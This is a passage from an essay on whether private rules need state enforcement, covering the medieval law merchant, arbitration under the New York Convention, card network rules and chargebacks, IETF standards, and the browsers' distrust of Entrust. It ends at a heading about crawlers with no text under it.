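The phrase "law merchant" has misled people too. *The Medieval Law Merchant* (Kadens, 2015) argues that medieval trade left little room for a specialised law. The Latin term first appeared in the late thirteenth century, only in England, and referred mainly to procedure. A royal charter of 1303 told officials to give merchants speedy justice "according to the Law Merchant", but it required contract disputes to be settled by the customs of the fair or town where the parties had made the deal. This suggests that merchants did not follow the same rules everywhere.

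Foster (2005), in *Foundation Myth as legal formant*, thinks historians and their opponents have both been too quick to treat merchant law as a single body of law. Rules on sales and partnerships varied a good deal from place to place. Maritime law may have been more uniform, and banking practice was international because a fairly close community of financiers shared it. If Foster is right, common rules were most likely where their users already formed a close group, as the diamond dealers later did.

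### How the medieval story came together

The claim that merchants everywhere obeyed one law became popular during political quarrels in seventeenth-century England. Around 1619 Sir John Davies, a lawyer writing in support of James I, declared that the law merchant was the same in all countries. Foster explains that Davies wanted foreign trade to fall under some law other than the common law, which prevented the king from raising certain revenues without Parliament. In 1622 the merchant Gerard Malynes repeated the idea in a popular handbook.

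Dyble (2025), in *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis*, examines where the modern version of the thesis came from. Scholars usually trace it to Levin Goldschmidt, a German jurist who published a history of commercial law in 1891, and Sachs calls it the Goldschmidt thesis. Dyble shows that Goldschmidt never used the phrase *lex mercatoria* in that book and warned readers not to exaggerate how uniform medieval rules were.

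Dyble suggests that the first modern advocate was William Mitchell, who won a Cambridge prize in 1903 with an essay he wrote as an undergraduate. Mitchell admitted that the law merchant was "vague and indefinite" on many points. He had found a slow movement towards shared principles, such as the negotiability of bills of exchange, which were written orders to pay that one holder could pass to another. But he wrote about this movement as if it were already a body of law.

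The lawyer Clive Schmitthoff, who had emigrated from Germany to Britain, popularised a stronger version in 1961. He was preparing a conference on trade law for lawyers from both sides of the Cold War, so he had reason to avoid making that law look like a Western invention. Dyble argues that he therefore relied on *The Romance of the Law Merchant*, a 1923 book by the barrister Wyndham Bewes, which traced some of European commercial law to the Arab world, mostly based on a list of borrowed words. Dyble infers much of this from Schmitthoff's footnotes, but the evidence is fairly good because Schmitthoff quoted a French historian in Bewes's translation and apparently mistook "M.", short for "Monsieur", for an initial.

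Earlier writers had asked how the law merchant differed from Roman law or the English common law. Schmitthoff instead treated it as independent of the law of states, a claim Dyble considers much less plausible.

Some of the story holds up. Merchants did develop new legal principles, and Dyble accepts that some of these crossed borders. Merchants also had quicker procedure and easier rules of evidence, including the right to use their account books as proof. The 1990 model is mathematical, so it still shows that a judge with no power to enforce rulings could keep traders honest under certain conditions, whether or not such a judge ever sat in Champagne. But the model has lost its main historical example, and the modern cases are less private than they look. Even the New York diamond club began to wait for a court before expelling anyone.

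### How a private award becomes enforceable

Modern traders can rely on courts in much the same way across most of the world because of the Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards, which states adopted in New York in 1958. Timor-Leste became its 172nd member in January 2023.

Suppose a German company sells machines to a buyer in Vietnam, under a contract that sends disputes to arbitration in Singapore. The buyer doesn't pay, and the arbitrators award the seller $2 million. The buyer has a bank account in the Netherlands, but the arbitrators have no power to seize the money in it. All four countries belong to the Convention, so the seller can proceed as follows.

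1. The process starts with a written agreement to arbitrate. If the buyer had tried to sue in a member state's court instead, that court would have had to send the case to arbitration at the seller's request, unless the agreement was void or impossible to carry out.
2. The arbitrators hear the case and make their award. The buyer can ask a court in Singapore to set it aside, on grounds that Singapore's own law lays down.
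3. The seller brings the award and the arbitration agreement to a Dutch court, with translations if necessary.
4. The Dutch court has to treat the award as binding and enforce it under Dutch procedure. It may not impose much heavier conditions or fees than it would for a Dutch award.
5. The buyer can object, but only on the grounds listed in the Convention.
6. If the objections fail, Dutch officials can take the money from the account.

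The court may refuse if the buyer proves one of five things:

- a party lacked the legal capacity to make the arbitration agreement, or the agreement was invalid;
- the buyer had no proper notice of the case or no chance to present its side;
- the arbitrators decided something that the parties had not submitted to them;
- the choice of arbitrators or the procedure departed from what the parties had agreed;
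- the award is not yet binding, or a court in the country where the arbitrators made it has suspended it or set it aside.

The court can also refuse enforcement on its own initiative if its law does not allow arbitration of that type of dispute, or if enforcement would conflict with its country's public policy.

A mistake about the facts or the law is not on the list, so the Dutch court may have to enforce the award even if it thinks the arbitrators misread the contract. Courts could have used the public policy exception to avoid this, but many have read it narrowly. In *Parsons & Whittemore* (1974), an American company had abandoned work on a paperboard mill in Egypt when war broke out in 1967, and it lost the arbitration that followed. It argued that enforcement would offend American policy because the United States and Egypt had broken off relations. A federal appeals court in New York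 enforced the award and limited the exception to violations of a country's "most basic notions of morality and justice".

A private arbitration award is often easier to enforce abroad than a public court's judgment, because no treaty on foreign court judgments has nearly as many members as the New York Convention, which covers arbitration awards. States that join the convention use their own legal systems to enforce arbitrators' decisions and keep only a limited right to refuse.

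This helps most where reputation is weakest, as with a trader who is about to leave the business, because a court can still seize any assets he has within its reach. But the Convention does not help parties who never agreed to arbitrate, such as, potentially, an AI agent's provider and a shop whose ordinary web pages the agent uses.

### How private texts bind banks

Courts also enforce private rules unrelated to arbitration. Snyder used the International Chamber of Commerce's rules on letters of credit as an example of private lawmaking. The current edition, UCP 600, took effect in 2007. Under Article 1, the rules apply when the letter of credit expressly states that it is subject to them, and the parties can change or exclude any of them.

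When a seller presents shipping documents and asks for payment, the rules give the bank at most five banking days to decide whether the documents match the letter of credit. If the bank refuses to pay, it must send a notice listing every discrepancy, or it can no longer claim that the documents are defective. The bank examines only the documents, so if they are in order but the corn turns out to be rotten, the bank still pays and the buyer has to pursue the seller.

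The Chamber cannot fine a bank that ignores these rules or seize its property. The seller sues, and a court applies the articles because the bank promised to follow them. In the United States, the Uniform Commercial Code expressly requires courts to do this, except where an article conflicts with one of the Code's few provisions that the parties cannot change.

Courts have also had to deal with fraud, which the Chamber left out of its rules. In *Sztejn v. J. Henry Schroder* (1941), a buyer told a New York court that the seller had filled fifty cases with cow hair and rubbish instead of the bristles he had ordered, and had then presented documents that looked correct. The court let his claim to block the payment proceed. American legislation later adopted an exception for serious fraud. UCP 600 still has none, so whether fraud can stop a payment depends on which country's courts hear the case.

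### Law without a state?

Some lawyers believe that arbitration awards, standard contracts and trade customs now form a "new *lex mercatoria*", a commercial law that belongs to no country. Hatzimihail (2008), in *The Many Lives—and Faces—of Lex Mercatoria*, divides its supporters into two camps. Autonomists, of whom the French scholar Berthold Goldman is the best known, insist that it is stateless. Goldman described it as general principles and customs that arise in international trade without reference to any national system. Integrationists accept a mix of national and non-national rules. Schmitthoff is one of them, even though the medieval merchants he described needed no state. Sceptics deny that such a law exists. Hatzimihail quotes a well-known English barrister who thought that arbitrators applying it were deciding "by the seat of their pants".

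Arbitrators have decided cases this way. In the *Norsolor* case, a French company and its Turkish agent had a contract that did not specify a governing law. Arbitrators in Vienna declined to choose between national laws and decided the case under *lex mercatoria*, in particular a duty of good faith. A Viennese appeal court set part of the award aside because it doubted that such a law was valid. Austria's supreme court restored the award in 1982, and the French courts then accepted it. Autonomists could point to an enforceable decision that rested on no country's contract law. But if the courts had rejected the award, the company would have owed nothing in practice.

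Autonomists reasonably answer that the losing side pays many awards without a court order. *One More Time With Feeling*, published by the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, disputes the common claim that private arbitration always takes place in the "shadow of the state". But voluntary payment is consistent with both views. Losers may pay to protect their reputations, or because they know a court would take the money anyway, and there is no court record when the threat of enforcement is enough. A better test would be whether losers with no assets in any member state still pay, but with 172 members there can't be many of them.

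The two sides are also partly arguing about different things. Rules can be stateless because no legislature wrote them, and still depend on a state for enforcement when someone refuses to pay. This is true of the banking rules, and it was true of the award in *Norsolor*. Integrationists can easily accept this, but Goldman's position is harder to defend if "stateless" also covers enforcement.

French judges have gone further than most towards treating arbitration awards as stateless. In the *Putrabali* case, an Indonesian exporter sold pepper to a French buyer, and the cargo was lost at sea. Arbitrators in London first decided that the buyer did not have to pay. An English court set aside part of that award, and the arbitrators then made a second one in the exporter's favour. The buyer took the first award to France, where the highest civil court upheld its enforcement in 2007, reasoning that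 an international award is not attached to any national legal system. The Convention allows this because it lets courts refuse to enforce an annulled award but does not require them to. The buyer therefore owed the money in England but not in France, and a national court had settled the matter in each country.

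## The view that control of a needed network is enough

Card networks are the best example for the view that control of a needed network is enough to make private rules work. A card network can usually enforce its rules without a court, while the winner of an arbitration needs one if the loser refuses to pay. Money moves between banks through the network's system every day, so it can debit a fine from a bank's account. It can also stop carrying the payments of a bank that breaks the rules badly enough.

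### How card rules reach a shop that never signed them

Mastercard licenses banks, and the banks make the contracts with cardholders and merchants. A shop that accepts Mastercard therefore normally has no contract with Mastercard itself.

The network decides much of what a merchant's agreement with its acquirer contains. Mastercard (2026) requires acquirers to include the substance of its rules on matters such as which cards the merchant must accept, when it must get authorisation and what it may not charge customers. The acquirer and merchant can add their own terms only if they don't conflict with the network's rules. An acquirer that submits payments for a merchant without an agreement risks a charge of up to $2,500 a day. An acquirer whose agreement omits a required rule is still responsible for the merchant's conduct.

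The chain of contracts can be longer than this. A website that sells goods for other people and takes the card payments itself must have a contract with each seller that forbids sales the seller knows or should know are fraudulent. Someone who sells lamps through such a site is three contracts away from Mastercard but still has to follow a rule Mastercard wrote.

Cardholders benefit from rules in contracts they have never seen. Visa generally forbids merchants to set a minimum purchase. A customer whose Visa debit card is refused for a $4 coffee has no contract with Visa or the café's bank, so Visa tells her to notify her card's issuer. In the United States, merchants may set a minimum of up to $10 for credit cards, because Congress overrode the networks' rules in 2010.

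The network can also change the rules for everyone at once. Visa (2025) announced that on 1 April 2026 it would cut the level of fraud and disputes it allows a merchant from 2.2% to 1.5% in the United States, Canada, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. No merchant had to sign anything for the change to take effect. Mastercard also issues new standards "from time to time" and keeps the sole right to interpret them, although it does not require a bank to do anything the law clearly prohibits.

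Card network rules bind by contract, but the network can rewrite the contract. Banks accept this because a bank without Visa or Mastercard would lose customers to one that had them, and many shops are in the same position. They do consent, but their consent depends on how much they need the network.

### The bank quarrels behind the rulebook

Bank of America started the BankAmericard in Fresno, California, in September 1958 by mailing about 60,000 cards to people who had not asked for them. The journalist Joseph Nocera tells the story in *A Piece of the Action* (1994). The bank had expected about 4% of accounts to fall behind on payments, but 22% did. Thieves stole cards, and some merchants joined in the fraud. Including advertising and overhead, the bank lost close to $20 million.

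At first Bank of America dealt with both the shops and the cardholders, so it could at least sort out its own mistakes. From 1966 it licensed the card to banks in other states, and a customer of a Seattle bank could then use it in a shop signed up by a bank in Ohio. Dee Hock, a Seattle banker who became Visa's first chief executive, described the resulting problems in his memoirs. The shop's bank collected its money from the cardholder's bank straight away, so it had little reason to hurry with the paper sales slip, which the cardholder's bank needed to bill its customer. Most banks both issued cards and signed up shops, so they caused such delays as well as suffering from them. The banks also argued about fraud losses.

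In 1970 the licensees took over the programme through a company they owned jointly, National BankAmericard Inc., which could set the same procedures and deadlines for all of them. The company took the name Visa in 1976. No legislature had told the banks to do this, which supports the case for private rules. But the banks were writing rules mainly for one another, as diamond dealers do, and the shops were not members. Visa stopped being an association of banks shortly before it sold shares to the public in 2008.

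### Counting fraud and disputes

Visa gives every acquirer, and every large merchant, a monthly score for payments made without the physical card:

(fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled payments

A single purchase with a stolen card can count twice in Visa's monitoring program, once when the issuer reports the fraud and again when it disputes the payment. Checkout.com, an acquirer, explains the charges in *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*. These limits and charges applied in most of the world from April 2026.

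| Who is over the limit | Score | Charge per fraud report or dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Acquirer, "above standard" | 0.5% to just under 0.7% | $4 |
| Acquirer, "excessive" | 0.7% or more | $8, for its merchants with a score of 0.5% or more |
| Merchant, "excessive" | 1.5% or more, and about 1,500 reports and disputes in the month | $8 |

Visa does not charge for a first breach in any twelve months. After that, it charges $8 for each report or dispute. An online shop with 120,000 Visa payments in a month reaches the limit at 1,800 reports and disputes, which would cost it $14,400 on top of the refunds.

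A shop with 20,000 payments would need a score of 7.5% to reach 1,500 reports and disputes, so the merchant limit mainly affects large sellers. Small shops have to worry instead about their acquirer's score, which Visa measures across all the acquirer's merchants. An acquirer close to 0.5% can improve its score by dropping a few small shops with bad records.

The programme that Visa replaced in 2025 reached smaller businesses directly. Chase's *Visa Dispute & Fraud Monitoring Programs Guide* (2022) set out that merchants entered it at 100 disputes a month and a ratio of 0.9%. A merchant at that level paid nothing for four months and then $50 per dispute, and after a year it could lose the right to accept Visa. According to Digital Transactions' *A Year into VAMP, Visa Issues New Dispute Resolution Tools* (2026), the new programme merged five old ones, which together had 38 different procedures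 for correcting problems.

Under its *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025), Mastercard instead calculates the ratio by dividing a merchant's chargebacks in one month by its payments in the month before. This can disadvantage seasonal businesses. For example, a toy shop might make 50,000 sales in December and 10,000 in January. If 150 December customers dispute their purchases in January, the ratio is 0.3%, but if they wait until February, it is 1.5%. According to IXOPAY's *Mastercard GMAP* (2026), a revised programme due on 1 April 2027 will count fraud reports together with other chargebacks, as Visa does, and will score acquirers as well as merchants.

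Mastercard applies a general scale of fines to rules that have no special programme. For the most serious category, which includes failing to monitor merchants, it can charge a bank up to $25,000 for a first violation and up to $100,000 for a fourth within twelve months. Mastercard fines the acquirer, which is the merchant's bank, even when the merchant broke the rule. The acquirer then recovers the money from the merchant if their agreement allows it, often by holding back part of the next payout.

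### The list of terminated merchants

Mastercard keeps a shared database called MATCH Pro, short for Mastercard Alert To Control High-risk Merchants. An acquirer that drops a merchant for certain reasons, such as fraud or too many chargebacks, must add that merchant to the database. Every acquirer must also search the database, normally before signing up a new merchant.

The judge in the game theory model had a similar list of unpaid judgments, which worked only if traders kept the same names. Mastercard has partly solved that problem by letting acquirers enter up to five of a business's main owners and by searching for matching addresses and similar-sounding names. Someone who closes one web shop and opens another under a new name may still be found.

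Mastercard lets an acquirer take on a listed merchant, much as cotton firms could still deal with an expelled member. But an acquirer has an extra reason to refuse, because it would have to cover the merchant's chargebacks if the merchant disappeared. Listings last five years, which is a long time for an online shop to go without card payments.

A merchant who thinks a listing is wrong must first go to the acquirer that made it. The acquirer must answer questions within seven days and a request for removal within thirty. Mastercard forbids acquirers to threaten merchants with the list to collect minor debts, which suggests that some have done so. Mastercard itself can also list a merchant while investigating it, and deletes the entry if it clears the merchant. In these investigations the acquirer, not the merchant, has fifteen days to contest Mastercard's preliminary finding.

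Mastercard has also started requiring much faster action against suspected scams. Paysight's *Mastercard Scam Merchant Monitoring Program 2026* (2026) explains that from 24 July 2026 an acquirer had to investigate a merchant within 72 hours of certain warning signs, and block the merchant's Mastercard payments immediately if it found a scam. Paysight, which writes for merchants in high-risk trades, complains that honest businesses can trigger these warnings because of how their data looks.

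### The standard for card data

A shop that stores card numbers carelessly can harm banks it has never dealt with. If thieves copy the numbers, hundreds of issuers may have to replace cards and cover losses from fraudulent purchases. The main networks therefore agreed in 2004 on a common security standard, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which they enforce through acquirers.

After a theft of card data, Mastercard can require the acquirer to bring in an approved forensic investigator within 72 hours. It can charge the acquirer up to $100,000 for each violation of the standard and up to $25,000 a day for failing to follow the investigation procedure. If the theft affects at least 50,000 Mastercard accounts, it may also make the acquirer contribute to the issuers' costs. It calculates this contribution by multiplying the number of accounts at risk by a fixed sum, and may subtract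 a deductible.

In the United States and Canada, this last charge depends heavily on what the shop did before the breach. Mastercard halves it if at least 75% of the shop's payments went through chip-reading terminals and waives it at 95%, provided the shop meets other conditions, such as having had no other breach in the past year. It makes similar reductions for online shops that use tokens. A shop can therefore work out in advance how much a safer system would save it after a breach, which is more useful than a general duty to be careful. Nevada wrote the private standard into state law, so a merchant there can have a legal duty to follow it even if its contract doesn't require it.

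### One disputed purchase

Suppose a woman pays $300 by Mastercard for an espresso machine, which arrives with a cracked water tank. The shop refuses to refund her or replace it, so she complains to her bank.

The bank has to choose a ground for the dispute and enter it as a reason code. Mastercard's *Chargeback Guide Merchant Edition* (2023) separates goods that never arrived from goods that were defective or not as described. Visa has its own numbered conditions, and its *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language* shows that it often has to adjust them, for example on how long a customer must wait before disputing a cancelled order. The ground determines what the customer has to show. If the machine is defective, she has to show, among other things, that she tried to settle the matter with the shop and that she returned the machine or offered to. A delivery receipt would defeat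 a claim that the machine never arrived, but not a claim that it came with a cracked tank.

Chargeflow, a company that fights chargebacks for merchants, says that a Visa cardholder usually has 120 days to dispute a charge, or up to 540 in some cases, and that Mastercard's usual limit is also 120 days.

Her bank gives her a provisional credit and sends the chargeback through the network. The acquirer loses the $300 and takes it from the shop. CardPaymentOptions' *How to Fight Chargebacks* explains that this happens before the shop has given its side.

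Elavon, another acquirer, has 45 days from receiving a Mastercard dispute to send a rebuttal, according to the timetable it publishes for its merchants. The shop may have much less, because the acquirer needs time to check the evidence and forward it. In Chargeflow's example for Visa disputes, the acquirer Adyen gives merchants nine days for payments it processes locally in the United States and Canada, and eighteen elsewhere. The shop has to show that the claim is invalid. It might send photographs taken before dispatch or its correspondence with the customer, but Elavon warns that verbal agreements and CCTV images won't help.

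If the shop's evidence doesn't persuade the woman's bank, the bank has 45 days to open pre-arbitration, a last exchange in which either side can accept the loss. Elavon then has 30 days to respond. If Elavon doesn't accept the loss, the bank has ten days to take the case to arbitration. If everyone uses all the time allowed, Mastercard receives the case after 130 days.

Mastercard wrote the rules and also arbitrates the dispute. Its staff decide from the documents, and the two banks are the only parties. The losing bank pays fees that can reach several hundred dollars, possibly more than the machine cost, so both banks have good reason to settle. Even an ordinary dispute costs an American bank between $9.08 and $10.32 to process, according to Mastercard's *What's the true cost of a chargeback in 2025*.

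Most disputes have to end early because there are so many of them. Visa (2026) reports processing 106 million in 2025, 35% more than in 2019, and Mastercard cites a projection of 286 million chargebacks across all networks in 2026. Disputes at Visa grew much more slowly than payments, though Visa presents its figure as a growing problem. Its annual reports show about 138 billion payments in 2019 and more than 250 billion in 2025, when only about one payment in 2,400 led to a dispute.

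### What Congress required in 1974

Before 1974, an American bank might still demand payment from a cardholder whose goods never arrived. The bank had already paid the shop, and its contract with the cardholder often said that a dispute with the shop did not excuse the cardholder from paying.

The Fair Credit Billing Act gave cardholders two kinds of protection. One covers billing errors, which include unauthorised charges, goods that never arrived and goods that differed from what the buyer agreed to. The cardholder must write to the bank within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. The bank must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the matter within two billing cycles or 90 days, whichever is shorter. Meanwhile, it may not try to collect the disputed amount or report it as overdue.

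The other protection covers complaints about the quality of goods that the buyer has accepted. A cardholder who has first tried in good faith to settle with the shop can use against the bank most of the arguments she could use against the shop. In general, the purchase must also have cost more than $50 and taken place in her home state or within 100 miles of her home. She can withhold only what she still owes on it. These limits made some sense when most people used cards in nearby shops. The woman with the espresso machine would have much less certain protection if she had bought it online from another state or had already paid her bill.

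The Act deals with the customer and the bank that issued the card, but it does not entitle the issuer to recover anything from the shop's bank. Without a further rule, issuers would have had to seek the money from distant merchants themselves. The networks already let banks return sales slips for procedural faults, such as a large sale that the shop had made without authorisation. When the networks extended this to customers' complaints, the issuer could pass the loss back to the bank that had signed up the shop.

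The networks also gave cardholders more than Congress had required. Chargebacks for defective goods have no 100-mile limit, and cardholders can use them after paying the bill. They cover debit cards, although the main American statute on debit payments, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, does not cover complaints about the quality of goods. They are also available in countries with no equivalent law.

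This history poses a problem for two of the views about private rules. The networks extended chargebacks to cases that no statute covered, which is hard to explain if private rules always need the state. But control of a network probably would not have been enough to produce chargebacks in the first place. Before 1974 the banks controlled their networks and still wrote contracts that left the customer to pay. Once the Act made issuers liable, they had a strong reason to want a way to pass the loss on. Extending chargebacks beyond the statute was then fairly cheap for the networks, because confident cardholders spend more and merchants bear most of the cost of refunds.

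### Making each party answer for the next

Defenders of the card system think its main lesson is that liability for each loss should fall first on someone who can control the next party down the chain. The network can't inspect millions of shops, but it can fine a few thousand banks. A bank can check the shops it signs up, watch their disputes and hold back their money.

Airlines, for example, sell tickets months before the flight. If an airline goes bankrupt, thousands of passengers will dispute their payments, and the acquirer has to cover the refunds with little hope of getting the money back. A sensible acquirer therefore studies an airline's finances before it signs, and may keep part of the ticket money in reserve. This benefits passengers, who know nothing about those finances. Mastercard also requires an acquirer to get its written consent before taking on a new airline, cruise line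 or travel agency of the kind that collects large sums in advance.

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman worked out the general argument in *Gatekeepers* (1986), which is about making third parties liable for misconduct they could prevent by refusing to cooperate. He thought this works only where the gatekeeper can detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost and the wrongdoer can't find a more lenient gatekeeper. Card networks meet both conditions fairly well. Acquirers see every payment and dispute, and a merchant that one acquirer drops for fraud will appear on the list when it applies to another.

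The chargeback also removes a difficulty in the private judge model, where victims complained only if the award was worth more than the cost of complaining. A cardholder can complain in a few minutes and at no charge, so even a $20 purchase may be worth disputing. But she still has to notice the problem. A modern Francis Newton, who gave slightly short weight to people who never checked, would have an excellent dispute score, so Visa's low dispute rate shouldn't be read as a measure of honest dealing.

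The chain also has to include the firms the rules are meant to govern. Mastercard holds the acquirer responsible for any outside firm whose services a merchant uses in connection with card payments. An AI agent that shops for the cardholder is not working for the merchant, so this rule would not obviously cover its provider.

### When the shop is right

Merchants object most to friendly fraud, in which a customer receives what she ordered and disputes the payment anyway. CardPaymentOptions puts it at well over half of all disputes. That figure deserves caution, because nobody outside the sale can easily tell a lie from an honest misunderstanding, and firms that sell help with chargebacks benefit from a high estimate. Still, a procedure that makes it so easy to dispute a payment must encourage some dishonest complaints.

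Fighting a false claim is often not worth the trouble. As Constantinescu points out, the merchant needs staff or software to collect the evidence. On a $40 sale, this can easily cost more than the refund. A chargeback settles only who bears the loss within the card system, so the merchant can still sue the customer for the price, but few will do so for $40.

Visa's scoring formula gives merchants a reason to refund disputed payments rather than contest them. Visa leaves out disputes settled through a pre-dispute service, such as Rapid Dispute Resolution, which refunds customers automatically under conditions the merchant sets. It still counts disputes that the merchant contests and wins. So a shop near the 1.5% limit can protect its score by refunding a customer it believes is lying, but proving her wrong would not help its score. The one exception is for fraud claims, where Visa can take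 the fraud report out of the count if the shop links the disputed payment to earlier purchases on the same card that the customer never questioned, for example by showing that they came from the same device.

Merchants also have no independent judge to appeal to. A bank that thinks Mastercard has fined it wrongly can ask the company's Chief Franchise Officer for a review within 30 days, for which Mastercard may charge $500. The officer may decide not to act, and any recommendation is final. After a data breach, an appeal costs $5,000 and has to argue that Mastercard departed from its own rules. Only the bank can bring either appeal, and it may have little reason to try if its contract lets it pass the fine on to the merchant. This weakens the argument for putting liability on acquirers, because an acquirer that can pass on the whole bill has much less reason to police the merchant or contest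 a bad ruling than one that bears the loss.

A merchant with enough at stake can sometimes get into court. In 2010, thieves stole card data from Genesco, an American shoe and hat retailer. Visa charged Genesco's two acquirers about $13.3 million, which they collected from Genesco under their agreements with it. Genesco had no contract with Visa, so in *Genesco v. Visa*, filed in Tennessee in 2013, it claimed the right to sue in the acquirers' place. It argued that the charges were penalties unenforceable under contract law. The court let the case proceed, but the parties later settled, leaving the legal question open. Few shops could afford such a lawsuit. A shop that dislikes the rules can also stop taking cards, but most would lose too many sales. This is one reason merchants have fought the networks over fees in antitrust cases for decades.

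The defenders' best answer is that card networks have too many disputes to study each one closely. The diamond and cotton arbitrators had few enough cases to do that. No court or tribunal could do it for 286 million chargebacks at ten dollars each. A quick procedure will get some of them wrong, but a shop with thousands of sales can cover the cost of those errors in its prices.

That is a fair answer for the $300 espresso machine. It is much weaker for the list of terminated merchants, because a shop that can no longer take cards cannot spread the loss over its other sales. Listings are also far rarer than chargebacks, so it would be practical for the networks to let someone outside the card system review them.

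## The view that voluntary standards can govern

The IETF has none of the powers that make card rules effective. It has no contracts with the companies that use its standards, and it cannot fine or disconnect them. Its specifications are public and adopting them is voluntary, yet almost every device on the internet follows the main ones. This is the best evidence that voluntary standards can govern.

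### How a draft becomes a standard

The procedure comes from RFC 2026, a 1996 document that the IETF has since amended. (RFC stands for "request for comments", the numbered series in which the IETF publishes its standards.) Anyone can begin by posting an Internet-Draft, which has no official standing and expires after six months unless someone updates it. If enough people want to work on the problem, the IETF may form a working group. The Internet Engineering Steering Group, a committee of senior engineers, must approve the charter that sets out what the group may work on. Participants join as individuals, and most of the work happens on public mailing lists.

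When the working group's chairs think a draft is finished, they issue a last call for objections. If the draft survives, the steering group issues another last call, this time to the whole IETF, lasting at least two weeks. The steering group's members then review the text, and any of them can hold it up over a serious flaw. The IETF then publishes it as a Proposed Standard. Promotion to full Internet Standard requires at least two independent implementations that work together and a record of successful use.

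Working groups decide by rough consensus, which Pete Resnick explained in RFC 7282 (2014). The chairs judge whether the group has dealt with every objection, rather than counting votes. Dealing with an objection can mean explaining why the group won't change the draft. A draft that a hundred people support may still lack rough consensus if five others have found a flaw that nobody has answered. There may even be rough consensus for a draft that five people support and a hundred oppose, if the group has already answered all their objections. This makes it harder for a company to win by filling the room with its employees.

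Someone who disagrees with a decision by the chairs of an IETF working group can appeal first to the chairs, then to the responsible member of the steering group, then to the whole steering group, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board. These appeals concern how the IETF made a standard, and no IETF body hears complaints that a company has violated one.

### Why people follow rules that nobody enforces

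A mail server that departs from the email standard gets an error code back from other servers, so its users suffer the loss immediately, without anyone having to rule on the violation.

Economists call this a coordination game. Suppose two firms must choose between formats A and B, and each earns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If one uses A, the other does best by using A too, even if the two firms will never deal again. In the prisoner's dilemma that the private judge had to solve, by contrast, a trader with an honest partner earned 1.5 by cheating and 1 by dealing honestly.

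By the same arithmetic, if both firms use B, neither gains by moving to A alone, even if they would earn 2 each if both used A. So a standard can keep people on a common format much more easily than it can move them to a better one.

Other rules restrict what a system does, even though it is able to do it. A spammer can follow the email format exactly and profit from sending mail that nobody wants. Breaking a rule that systems need in order to interoperate hurts whoever breaks it, but breaking a rule that only restrains them usually benefits the violator unless someone adds a penalty.

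### The order of 1983

Even the internet's most basic standard spread partly because the US Defense Department required it. The ARPANET, a research network the department funded, originally ran on a protocol called NCP. In March 1982 the department made TCP/IP, the pair of protocols that still carries most internet traffic, its standard for military networks. ARPANET sites had until 1 January 1983 to switch.

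Many sites were slow to prepare for the switch from NCP to TCP/IP. Vint Cerf, one of TCP/IP's designers, recalled in *How the Internet Came to Be* (1993) that the network's managers turned NCP off for a day in the middle of 1982, and for two days that autumn, to show that they were serious. They turned it off permanently on 1 January 1983. The IETF had no part in this, since it first met in 1986.

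Government backing does not guarantee that a standard will succeed. The American government later backed a rival set of protocols, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), which failed to displace TCP/IP. The historian Andrew Russell tells the story in *OSI: The Internet That Wasn't* (2013). From August 1990 federal agencies had to buy computers that supported OSI. By then TCP/IP was already running on many machines and came with widely used versions of the Unix operating system, so agencies could buy the required products and keep using TCP/IP. The government dropped the requirement in 1995.

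The Defense Department could switch off the old protocol in 1983 because it owned the network, whereas in 1990 the government could only tell its agencies what to buy. The move to TCP/IP is therefore at least as good evidence that control of a needed network is enough to enforce private rules as it is that such rules need the state.

### Twenty-eight years of IPv6

Nobody could repeat the 1983 switch later, because nobody ran the whole internet. IPv4, the version of the Internet Protocol in use since then, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, fewer than one per person. The IETF published the main specification for IPv4's replacement, IPv6, in December 1998. By 2026, about half of Google's users connected over IPv6, according to the company's public counter. Adoption is far above that level in France and far below it in Spain.

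The designers did not make IPv6 directly compatible with IPv4, so a machine that has only one cannot exchange data with a machine that has only the other unless something translates between them. A website that adds IPv6 therefore has to keep IPv4 too. Adding IPv6 brings it almost no new visitors, because internet providers give their IPv6 customers some way of reaching IPv4 sites. Network address translation also lets a whole household or office share one IPv4 address. Because IPv4 still works, most firms would have to pay for IPv6 now, while the benefit depends on everyone else adopting it.

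IPv6 spread faster where companies had their own reasons to adopt it. Mobile operators with millions of new customers could not get enough IPv4 addresses. Apple announced that from June 2016 every app submitted to its store had to work on an IPv6-only network. In February 2024, Amazon's cloud business began charging half a cent an hour for each public IPv4 address, or about $44 a year.

Half of the internet has moved to IPv6 without a general order, so it would be unfair to call IPv6 a failure of voluntary standards. But the move has taken decades, and rules for AI agents may not have that long to spread.

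### How Entrust lost the browsers' trust

Web certificates show how breaking a voluntary standard can come to carry a penalty. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it relies on a certificate to confirm that the site controls the bank's web address. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. An industry group, the CA/Browser Forum, writes the rules for certificates, including what they must contain and how soon an authority must cancel a faulty one. The forum cannot punish an authority that breaks the rules. But each browser maker keeps a list of the authorities its browser trusts, and the browser shows a full-page security warning for any site with a certificate from anyone else.

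Entrust, a long-established American certificate authority, reported in March 2024 that it had issued more than 26,000 certificates without a required link to its policies. The certificates worked normally in every browser, but the rules required Entrust to cancel them within five days, which would have forced its customers to install new ones quickly. Entrust at first declined to cancel them, and for a time it kept issuing certificates with the same fault.

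Engineers from the browser makers and elsewhere questioned Entrust on the public bug tracker run by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and more faults emerged. On 7 May Mozilla published a summary of the incidents and asked for a full report within a month. Entrust delivered one, but critics thought it repeated promises the company had made after similar problems in 2020.

On 27 June Google announced that Chrome would reject Entrust certificates issued after 31 October, a date it later moved to 11 November. Certificates issued before the cut-off would keep working until they expired, so customers had time to change supplier. Mozilla announced at the end of July that it would do the same from the end of November. Entrust arranged to sell certificates issued by another authority, SSL.com, and in January 2025 it sold its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo.

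No court took part, and less than four months passed between the first report and Google's decision. The forum's rules stayed much the same throughout. Entrust's business as an issuer ended because about two-thirds of web browsing goes through Chrome, so a certificate that Chrome rejects is almost worthless. Here again, the power came from controlling a network that others needed, but the browser makers used it to enforce rules that the certificate authorities had helped to write, and they argued the case in public first.

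All the certificates worked without the link, so the rule requiring it was the sort that only restrains certificate authorities. The browser makers turned it into the other sort, which authorities must keep in order to connect.

### A request to crawlers

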